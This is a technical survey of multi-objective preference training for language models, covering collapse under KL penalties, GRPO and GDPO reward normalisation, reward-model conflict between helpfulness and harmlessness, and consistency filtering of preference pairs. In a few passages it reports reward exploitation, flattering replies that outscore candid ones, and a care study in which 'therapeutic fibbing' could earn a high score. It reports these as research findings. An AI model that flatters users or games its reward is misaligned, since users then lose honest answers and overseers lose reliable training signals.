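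*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, the ideal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model might produce. That probability can still be too small for users to notice, so mode collapse can occur in practice. At β = 0.02, the flattering reply has less than one chance in a million.

### When raters disagree

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) described the same problem earlier, for opinions, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer the other, a model that simply maximises reward will always give the majority's answer. The paper calls the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

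A KL penalty carries the reference model's bias into the trained model. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the ideal policy's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea, but the reference model recommends tea 99 times out of 100. The trained model would recommend coffee only about 2% of the time, even though its reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

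To test whether reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This is limited evidence about opinions, because the probability of an exact text shrinks with every added word. Two answers that express the same opinion can differ enormously in probability just because one is longer, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

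Their remedy replaces most of the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the model's preferences match the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, it reduced the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. Average response length also rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and the text became somewhat less predictable.

Slocum and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.1, a more typical value, the ideal policy gives a response 99.9999% of the time if 80% of raters prefer it and the reference model is neutral. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model near the reference, so that a developer can set each separately. They recommend a setting between ordinary training and an exact match to the raters' proportions, since the exact match did not work best.

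Some disagreement between raters may be noise, in which case favouring the majority corrects errors. In one dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may be random. Correcting these errors matters particularly for honesty. If 80% of raters recognise the true answer, a model that reproduced their proportions would give the false one 20% of the time.

### Raters who prefer typical text

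Preference collapse can happen with a perfect reward model, but real reward models may add a bias of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as the response's real usefulness, $u(x,y)$, plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, plus noise that depends only on the prompt. The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

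$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Equally useful replies no longer keep their original relative odds. If α = 0.1, odds of 2 to 1 under the reference model become 4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 64 to 1 at β = 0.02.

To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, which rates correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each response was by its average log-probability per token under a large model without preference training. More typical responses got higher helpfulness ratings, with α estimated at 0.57 using one such model and 0.65 using another.

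This is good evidence that typical text gets higher ratings, but less clear evidence that raters are biased. The pairs matched on correctness but not on clarity or completeness, so raters may have preferred typical responses because they were easier to read. A developer also can't put 0.57 directly into the formula, because the test averaged log-probability per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

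Even a weak bias could change which reply scores highest for the discouraged user. With α = 0.1, again an invented value, the kind and candid reply would drop from the highest score to the lowest because it is so rare, and the bland reply would score highest. At β = 0.02, the ideal policy would then give the bland reply more than 99% of the time. Even sampling every reply during training would not prevent this collapse, because the bland reply now has the highest reward.

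Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy is a prompt, with no training, that asks for several responses and a probability for each. In creative writing, it made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers without probabilities. With up to 100 answers to a set of simple questions, GPT-4o reached 87% coverage when asked for probabilities and 93% when not.

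Neither kind of prompt helps much when someone asks one question and wants one reply. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompted to choose evenly between options, models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls.

### Raising the reward of rare good replies

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the ideal policy includes every good response. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for what counts as good. Among the sampled responses that reach it, MARA picks the one that the reference model finds likeliest, called the anchor $z$. Every good response then gets the reward

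$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr)$$

A good response gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference model. The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's imbalance, so all good responses become equally likely under the ideal policy. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

MARA's effect depends heavily on the threshold τ. With τ = 0.6 in the example, both the blunt reply and the kind and candid reply count as good. At β = 0.1, MARA raises the kind and candid reply from 2% to 22%. At β = 0.02, it lowers that reply from 99.5% to 49%, and the blunt reply also gets 49%. With τ = 0.8, only the kind and candid reply qualifies, and MARA changes nothing. MARA also can't give a bonus to a reply that training never samples.

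GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on Qwen2.5-3B by asking it to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarding both answers equally. With ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was more likely before training. According to the formula, equal rewards should have kept 1 more likely, so it can't explain the runs that collapsed to 2. Sampling and the path of training probably mattered as well. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

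In a test on open-ended chat, which is closer to an assistant's work, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and scored its replies with another.

| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of reply | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
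| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA's replies scored better than those from ordinary training, but the evidence that they were more varied is mixed. The count of distinct replies has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a clear increase. Neither version restored the semantic diversity the model had before training.

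In drug design, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method in all four comparisons. Two of the differences, of 4% and 12%, were statistically significant. None of these tests used separate rewards for honesty, empathy and helpfulness, so they do not show whether MARA would preserve performance on a goal that is lagging behind the others.

### Models that are too varied

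Language models can be too varied as well as too uniform. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide how often two answers from a model match by how often answers from two different people match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

The researchers tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level. For programming problems, the researchers measured similarity between solutions instead of exact matches. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64.

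Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. After about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller amounts of data sometimes moved the ratio further from 1, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before falling again. On the programming problems, fine-tuning moved the models towards the human level from above and below.

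They also prove that the gap between a model's matching rate and the human one is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore give responses about as varied as theirs.

Collapse is therefore not inevitable in language models or in fine-tuning. But this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the target is a varied set of human answers. When developers train with rewards and a small β, the target can be narrow, and more training brings the model closer to it.

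## Summed rewards in group-based reinforcement learning

The reward and β determine the target policy, but the algorithm moves towards it by comparing a few sampled responses. How it combines several scores into one comparison determines which differences between responses the model can learn from.

The groups that GRPO samples often contain between 4 and 16 responses. With several rewards, it adds up each response's scores to get a total $R_j$, then calculates the advantage:

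$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation from this group only. Using the group as the standard of comparison saves compute because GRPO doesn't need a second model to predict how well a response should score.

### What the sum hides

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, examines how this calculation handles several rewards. In its simplest example, a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on each of two goals. Suppose the first response earns nothing. If the second meets one goal, the totals are (0, 1) and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If it meets both, the totals are (0, 2), but the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap between the totals. The model therefore gets no stronger push towards a response that meets both goals than towards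 one that meets only one.

Not dividing by the standard deviation would fix this example, since the advantages would be ±0.5 and ±1. But two responses in a group with the same total would still get the same advantage, whichever goals they met. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that this is also true of continuous scores, because with the other responses fixed, GRPO assigns the same advantage to all combinations of scores that have the same total.

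Summing rewards is not always a fault, because two responses with equal totals are equally good if the weights express exactly how much the developer values each goal. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that summing the rewards before normalising them follows the developer's stated weights, while normalising each reward separately changes them. The information lost by summing matters when the developer wants a balance that the sum doesn't express.

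### Normalising each reward first

Liu and colleagues propose group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), which compares the responses on one goal at a time and then adds up the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is response $j$'s score on goal $k$, and $w_k$ is the goal's weight. A goal contributes nothing if every response scores the same on it. GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so they don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. In the two-response example, GDPO gives ±0.71 when the better response meets one more goal and ±1.41 when it meets two more.

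GDPO can give different advantages to responses with the same total reward. In a hypothetical group of four responses, one is only honest, one is only empathetic and two are only helpful. The table shows the advantages with equal weights, before batch normalisation.

| Response | Total score | GRPO | Honesty part | Empathy part | Helpfulness part | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only honest | 1 | 0 | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.87 | +0.13 |
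| Only empathetic | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.87 | +0.13 |
| Only helpful (each of two) | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.87 | −0.13 |

GRPO learns nothing from this group, while GDPO favours the honest and empathetic responses, but only because those qualities are rarer here. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect divides each goal's weight by the standard deviation of its scores in the group. This gives honesty and empathy a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1.73.

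With four responses and pass-or-fail scores, the weights can't differ by more than this. In a group of 16, a goal that only one response meets would count about twice as much as a goal that half of them meet. A goal that only one response misses gets the same extra weight, so GDPO also penalizes rare failures heavily.

### When the separate advantages cancel

GDPO can also fail to distinguish between responses. If two equally weighted rewards have the same sum for every response, a response that gains on one goal loses the same amount on the other. Its two separate advantages are then equal and opposite, so their sum is zero and remains zero after batch normalisation.

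This happens in one of Liu and colleagues' examples. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one goal and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1. They state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. The separate advantages for each goal are non-zero, at (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), but their formula adds them, which gives zero for all three responses.

The signal also weakens when rewards conflict only partly. *MO-GRPO* proposed the same separate normalisation in 2025, without the batch step. Its formula implies that when two rewards have correlation ρ, each one's correlation with the combined advantage is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. This is 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated, 0.32 when ρ = −0.8 and zero when ρ = −1. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded Qwen for a general preference score, which tends to favour long answers, and for staying close to a reference length.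 Separate normalisation left both scores almost unchanged, while GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36.

GDPO also fails to separate the flattering and bland replies to the discouraged user, which tie under GRPO when empathy has double weight. If a group contains only those two kinds of reply, normalisation gives every goal the same spread, whatever the original gap. The bland reply scores higher on honesty and helpfulness, and the flattering one scores higher on empathy, which counts double, so the weighted sum is again zero for both.

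### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, none of which concerns empathy or honesty. In the first, Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. GDPO did better on average over five runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 40.9% accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO. Training with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation failed to teach the format.

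For mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was rewarded for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, both methods taught it to keep its answers short, but correctness dropped during that time. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to decline again and its longest responses grew sharply, while both measures kept improving under GDPO. Lu and Jiang saw similar declines in accuracy under GRPO.

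The table shows results on AIME, a difficult competition with 30 problems.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

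GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't prevent it. In fifteen comparisons across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. Its heavy penalty for rare failures may explain this, since a single overlong response in a group of 16 gets a length advantage of −3.75.

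The coding task first rewarded passing tests and giving short answers. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four sets of problems. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's code had fewer errors and fewer of its answers were too long.

### Why a larger weight may not rescue a hard goal

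When the score on one goal falls, the obvious response is to raise that goal's weight relative to the others. Liu and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-R1-7B by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, in no consistent direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the goals, and GRPO's formula suggests how. If no response in a group meets the hard goal, all the scores on it are equal and subtracting the mean removes them. Only the easy goal is left, and its weight cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the model gets the same push towards the easy goal whatever the weights. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 responses will contain no correct answer.

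A conditional reward works better than a plain sum because it grants the easy reward only if the response also meets the hard goal. If brevity is the easy goal, correctness is the hard one, and each is worth 1, a plain sum gives a short wrong answer and a long correct one the same total of 1. The condition lowers the short wrong answer's total to 0, leaves the long correct one at 1, and still gives a short correct answer 2. When every response in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that group, but it isn't rewarded for brevity alone.

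On AIME, the condition raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO, which is better than before training. But the share of overlong answers rose to 29.2% under GRPO and 12.3% under GDPO. Lowering the weight on length now steadily produced longer answers, which made the weights more useful.

In the example of the discouraged user, a developer could count empathy only when honesty is at least 0.8. The flattering reply would then total 0.5 and the bland reply 1.1, however much weight empathy has. A larger weight would benefit the kind and candid reply most, but only if the model produces that reply during training. With a threshold of 0.5, the bland reply's empathy would also count, and enough weight on empathy would again put it ahead of the blunt reply.

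*What Broke & Why* also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. The developers tried four versions of separate normalisation, and none beat a single score with that condition. This is weak evidence against GDPO because one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, but the developers also blame the method for diluting the signal from correct answers.

### Later comparisons

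Other researchers have since compared GRPO and GDPO, with mixed results. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling training and used a newer version of the test. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models with seven rewards. Two studies come closer to an assistant's goals. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) included a test on helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to care for simulated dementia patients.

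| Study and measure | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, tool-calling accuracy | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, average pass rate on code | 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Liang and colleagues, average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 billion | 3.26 | 3.20 |
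| Song and colleagues, quality of care (0 to 1) | 9 billion | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Only the caregiver study shows a large gain. Liang and colleagues also found that GDPO's tool-calling correctness dropped as they increased the number of rewards from one to three. Correctness under GRPO stayed fairly stable, but the model learned the added goals less well. Liang and colleagues argue that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting goals still compete within each update.

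GDPO's gains may also come less from restoring lost distinctions than from putting the rewards on the same scale. In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so a plain sum favoured correctness. *MO-GRPO* reports a similar mismatch in training Llama-3.2-3B to translate into Chinese, where readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. After training with GRPO, 68.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% when each reward was normalised separately. In a similar English–Japanese test, fixing each reward's scale in advance prevented this kind of reward exploitation about as well as normalising within each group.

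Hu and colleagues' method keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the divisor, so two responses in a group with the same total still get the same advantage. Yet its average pass rate was 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than GDPO's at every model size.

### Noise, ties and related goals

GDPO normalises each reward separately. He and colleagues show that once a model has nearly mastered a goal, this amplifies the remaining noise until it counts as much as a real difference on another goal. Suppose an AI judge gives seven replies 0.90 for honesty and an eighth 0.92. The eighth gets an honesty advantage of about +2.5, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. This is a particular risk for goals like honesty and empathy when a judge's scores are imprecise. He and colleagues reduce the weight of rewards that vary little relative to their average, which raised the larger model's accuracy under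 GDPO from 35.6% to 36.6%.

Rewards that rise and fall together cause a different problem, because a sum counts what they share more than once. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this overlap before adding the advantages. With three or four rewards, training scores were higher than GDPO's in all ten paired runs, but accuracy on new problems was not. The correction can also train the model to do worse on a goal. With two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, this happens to the lower-weighted goal once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run, the score for correct format fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

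Song and colleagues' caregiver study is the closest of these tests to empathy. The rewards covered progress on the care task, respectful communication, the patient's final state, and reductions in distress and resistance. GDPO lowered the rate of serious safety violations from 11.5% under GRPO to 7.6%. The researchers' own method also scored each turn of the conversation, replaced standardised scores with ranks, and let a safety violation cancel all other rewards. It reached 0.82 on quality of care, with violations in 2.1% of conversations. Adding only the safety rule to GDPO cut violations to 2.8% but lowered quality from 0.74 to 0.72.

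Using ranks alone raised GDPO's quality score to 0.77. It also removed GDPO's preference for rarer qualities. In the group with one honest, one empathetic and two helpful responses, ranking gives all four an advantage of zero, as GRPO does. So a method can improve on GDPO without distinguishing between these responses as GDPO does.

The patients were simulated and another AI model did the scoring, although caregivers and experts also preferred the new method's replies to the baselines'. The study had no reward for honesty, and one of the ten care strategies in the model's prompt was "therapeutic fibbing", so an untrue reply could comfort the patient and score well on care.

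## Conflict inside the preference data and the reward model

GRPO and GDPO both start from a separate score for each goal. Many developers instead train one reward model on preferences collected for different goals, and the goals can interfere with each other before reinforcement learning begins. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models to look for this interference. They studied helpfulness and harmlessness, which here mostly means refusing dangerous or offensive requests, so the results apply to honesty and empathy only by analogy.

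Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences with one part for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They trained three reward models from each of six base models, one on each part of the dataset and one on both. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the reward models on 25 tasks. In most tasks, the reward model scores two responses and passes if the better one gets the higher score.

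### What a mixed reward model keeps

To measure what joint training preserves, Tanwar and Atanasova take all the test items that at least one of the two single-goal models got right. Behavioural retention is the share of these that the mixed model also got right:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

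Each $C$ is the set of items that a model scored correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, but varied widely. The table gives accuracy and retention for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Harmless model | Helpful model | Mixed model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following ordinary instructions | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 0.93 |
| Rejecting answers that only look helpful | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% | 0.24 |
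| Spotting factual errors | 32.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 0.40 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% | 0.87 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| Refusing unsafe requests (XSTest) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| Answering safe requests that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% | 0.68 |

Generic helpfulness and most simple refusals survived joint training, but factuality and resistance to superficially helpful answers mostly did not. This is direct evidence that a mixed reward can keep coarse, safe-looking behaviour while losing finer judgment. A policy trained on such a reward would gain little reward from learning what the reward model can't detect.

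However, when a request was dangerous rather than offensive, the mixed model usually scored the compliant response above the refusal.

Some of the mixed model's losses may also not be losses of skill. The factuality test has one correct answer out of four, and all three models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The harmless model's 74% on the misleading answers may not reflect good judgment, because the same model ranked the worse response higher on 82% of ordinary instructions. It may simply give lower scores to responses that look helpful, which would be enough to pass a test where the wrong answer is the one that looks helpful.

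Joint training also taught the mixed model to partly distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, which neither single-goal model had learned to do. On XSTest, the harmless model nearly always preferred refusing and the helpful model nearly always preferred answering, so each averaged about 52% over the two tasks. The mixed model averaged 75%. Retention barely reflects this improvement because it compares the mixed model on each half of the test with the single-goal model that is nearly always right on that half.

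Even when the mixed model ranked two responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than the specialists'. Smaller gaps between scores act like a larger β, so the policy would learn less from each comparison unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, as GRPO does.

The models are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and three of the six base models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. In the newer SmolLM2 family, the mixed version was less accurate on held-out HH-RLHF pairs than the single-goal versions were on theirs, by about 6 points for the smallest model, 4 for the middle one and 1 for the largest. Average retention on harmlessness tasks also rose with size, from 0.53 to 0.65 to 0.73. The GPT-2 models did not improve steadily with size, but the SmolLM2 trend suggests that a reward model with many billions of parameters might lose much less.

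### Neurons that serve both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the models. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its training data and ablated them by setting their activations to zero.

Ablating these neurons in the harmless model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. The same procedure in the helpful model lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote the goal their model was trained for and suppress the other.

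A simpler explanation for the second half of that claim is that the ablation weakened the models' preferences, moving nearly all the scores towards chance. The harmless model fell from 98.7% to 71% on requests it should refuse and rose from 5.8% to 33% on requests it should answer. A model that scores far below chance on the other goal's tasks will improve on them if anything weakens its preferences. The ablation does show that these neurons matter, since removing randomly chosen ones had less effect.

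The two single-goal models relied on many of the same neurons. About half of the neurons selected in either model were selected in both, compared with 30% when the same number of neurons in each layer was selected at random. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. This difference is too large to be explained by the size of the shared group, which is about twice as large as either of the others.

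Neurons shared by the helpfulness and harmlessness goals could be useful to both, for example by detecting what the user is asking for. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They ran the same input through the helpful model and the harmless model, then copied the activations of each model's shared neurons into the mixed model, one model at a time. The test scored +1 if both copies changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions.

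On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. This suggests that the two goals compete, because training for each goal had made the same neurons push the decision in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the average was only −0.04, so there was almost no sign of conflict.

The two specialists also disagree most on the harmlessness tasks, where one often scores above 90% and the other below 20%. Copying the neurons that carry those decisions should therefore push the mixed model in opposite directions. The experiment locates the disagreement in the shared neurons, but it doesn't show that giving each goal its own neurons would remove it. Developers can also avoid the competition by training a separate reward model for each goal and combining their scores.

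### Measuring conflict in a dataset

The reward model learns these disagreements from its data, so it would help to know how much conflict a dataset contains. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, propose a measure called Alignment Dimension Conflict. They train a reward model on a whole dataset with $n$ goals and record its accuracy $u_k$ on each goal. Then they train a copy further on goal $i$ alone and record the new accuracies $\bar{u}_k$. The measure squares every drop on the other goals, ignores improvements, and averages over the choice of $i$:

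$$\text{ADC} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \min(\bar{u}_k - u_k,\ 0)^2\right]$$

If extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 12 points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 5, the dataset's score is the mean of the squared drops, (144 + 25)/2, or 84.5. HH-RLHF scored 85.0 and UltraFeedback 67.2.

Jiang and colleagues also built Hummer, a dataset with six goals, including accuracy and empathy. Its conflict score was only 9.0. GPT-4 scored the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair on every goal, and the researchers assigned the pair to the goal with the largest gap between the two scores. For 11.2% of the pairs, two or more goals had nearly equal gaps. A refined version of Hummer leaves these pairs out, yet its conflict score was slightly higher, at 9.6.

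The goals can conflict within a pair even when the score is low. Hummer's example for empathy is a user who feels overwhelmed by work and personal life. The preferred reply offers sympathy, a breathing exercise and permission to say no sometimes. The rejected one is less warm but suggests prioritising tasks, setting boundaries and delegating. A reward model trained on this pair learns to score the warmer reply higher, although many users would find the other more useful.

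### Keeping only pairs on which the goals agree

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through REWARD CONSISTENCY*, examine conflict within individual preference pairs. They call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every goal. In HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. The study's 2025 preprint, *REWARD CONSISTENCY*, reports that 40% fail on harmlessness.

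Consistent pairs are preferable because of how DPO learns. In the multi-objective versions that Xu and colleagues analyse, a second goal strengthens the push towards the preferred response if it also favours that response and weakens it otherwise. They prove that the two goals' contributions oppose each other if and only if the pair is inconsistent. The proof covers one pair at a time, so it doesn't rule out that training on a consistent pair does harm on other prompts. Brevity may have spread this way in Lu and Jiang's experiments.

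Deleting the inconsistent pairs preserves harmlessness but loses most of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues started with a model trained for harmlessness, which gave harmless replies to 90.4% of harmful requests and won 35.9% of helpfulness comparisons against the model before preference training. Training it on all the helpfulness pairs raised the win rate to 72.3% but cut the harmless rate to 56.5%. With only the consistent pairs, the harmless rate was 91.0%, but the win rate reached only 43.4%. Some of that shortfall may come from having less data.

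Their full method, reward consistency sampling, therefore creates new pairs. For each prompt, the model generates eight responses to add to the two in the original dataset. Reward models score all ten on each goal. The method discards every pair in which one response scores higher on one goal but lower on another. From the remaining pairs, it keeps the one with the largest difference in weighted total score.

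In one of their examples, the question is whether siblings should be allowed to marry. A reply that says no and explains the genetic and legal reasons scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. A vaguer reply scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a flat "no" scores 0.4 and 1.0. The method can pair the explained answer with the vague one because the explained answer scores higher on both goals. It can't pair the flat "no" with either of them, because the flat "no" is more harmless but less helpful than both.

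The next table shows the results of training Llama-3 on both goals at once.

| Training pairs | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 56.2% | 71.1% | 63.6% |
| New pairs, without the consistency filter | 94.0% | 70.1% | 82.0% |
| New pairs, with the filter | 96.3% | 77.0% | 86.7% |

Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 23.07%, which is the difference in points between the first and last rows of their table. Most of this gain comes from harmlessness, which rose by 40 points while helpfulness rose by 6. Sampling new responses and choosing pairs with a large gap accounts for 18.4 points of the average gain, and the filter adds 4.6.

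That is still a useful gain, and it also appeared with a third goal closer to honesty. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 57.0% with the original data, 66.2% with new pairs and 68.9% with the filter. But the harmlessness test contains only harmful requests, so a model that had become too quick to refuse would not score lower on it.

### What the filter removes

The scores for the discouraged user show how the filter could fail for honesty and empathy. The four replies form six pairs. The kind and candid reply beats the bland one on all three goals, but none of the other five pairs has a consistent winner. The kind and candid reply ties with the blunt one on honesty and helpfulness, so the filter would discard that pair unless its rule allows ties. It would also discard the comparison that teaches the model to prefer kind candour to flattery, because the kind and candid reply scores 0.1 lower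 than the flattering one on empathy.

If no response is both kind and candid, the prompt has no consistent pair and drops out of the training data. With eight new samples, this would happen on more than 99% of such prompts, unless the original dataset already contained such a reply. The model would learn almost nothing about discouraged users and would keep responding to them as before. Xu and colleagues found that the share of prompts without a consistent pair fell as they sampled more responses, but a reply this rare would need hundreds of samples.

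When they trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second on HelpSteer2, the filter raised the harmless rate from 70.0% to 84.2% but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 69.6% to 62.9%. In a similar experiment on UltraFeedback, they added back some mildly inconsistent pairs.

| Inconsistent pairs added | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
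| 10% | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| 20% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

A small amount of disagreement therefore did little damage and helped somewhat. This relaxed version seems better suited to honesty and empathy, because it could readmit the pair in which flattery beats the kind and candid reply by only 0.1. A developer might do better still by choosing which disagreements to keep instead of adding them back at random.

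### Rewriting prompts that allow only one goal

Some prompts don't allow a response that is both safe and helpful, so sampling more responses won't find one. If someone asks for help with a crime, a safe reply can hardly be helpful. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that on safety prompts more than 30% of a model's responses got the lowest helpfulness score. Generating 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 did not raise the scores.

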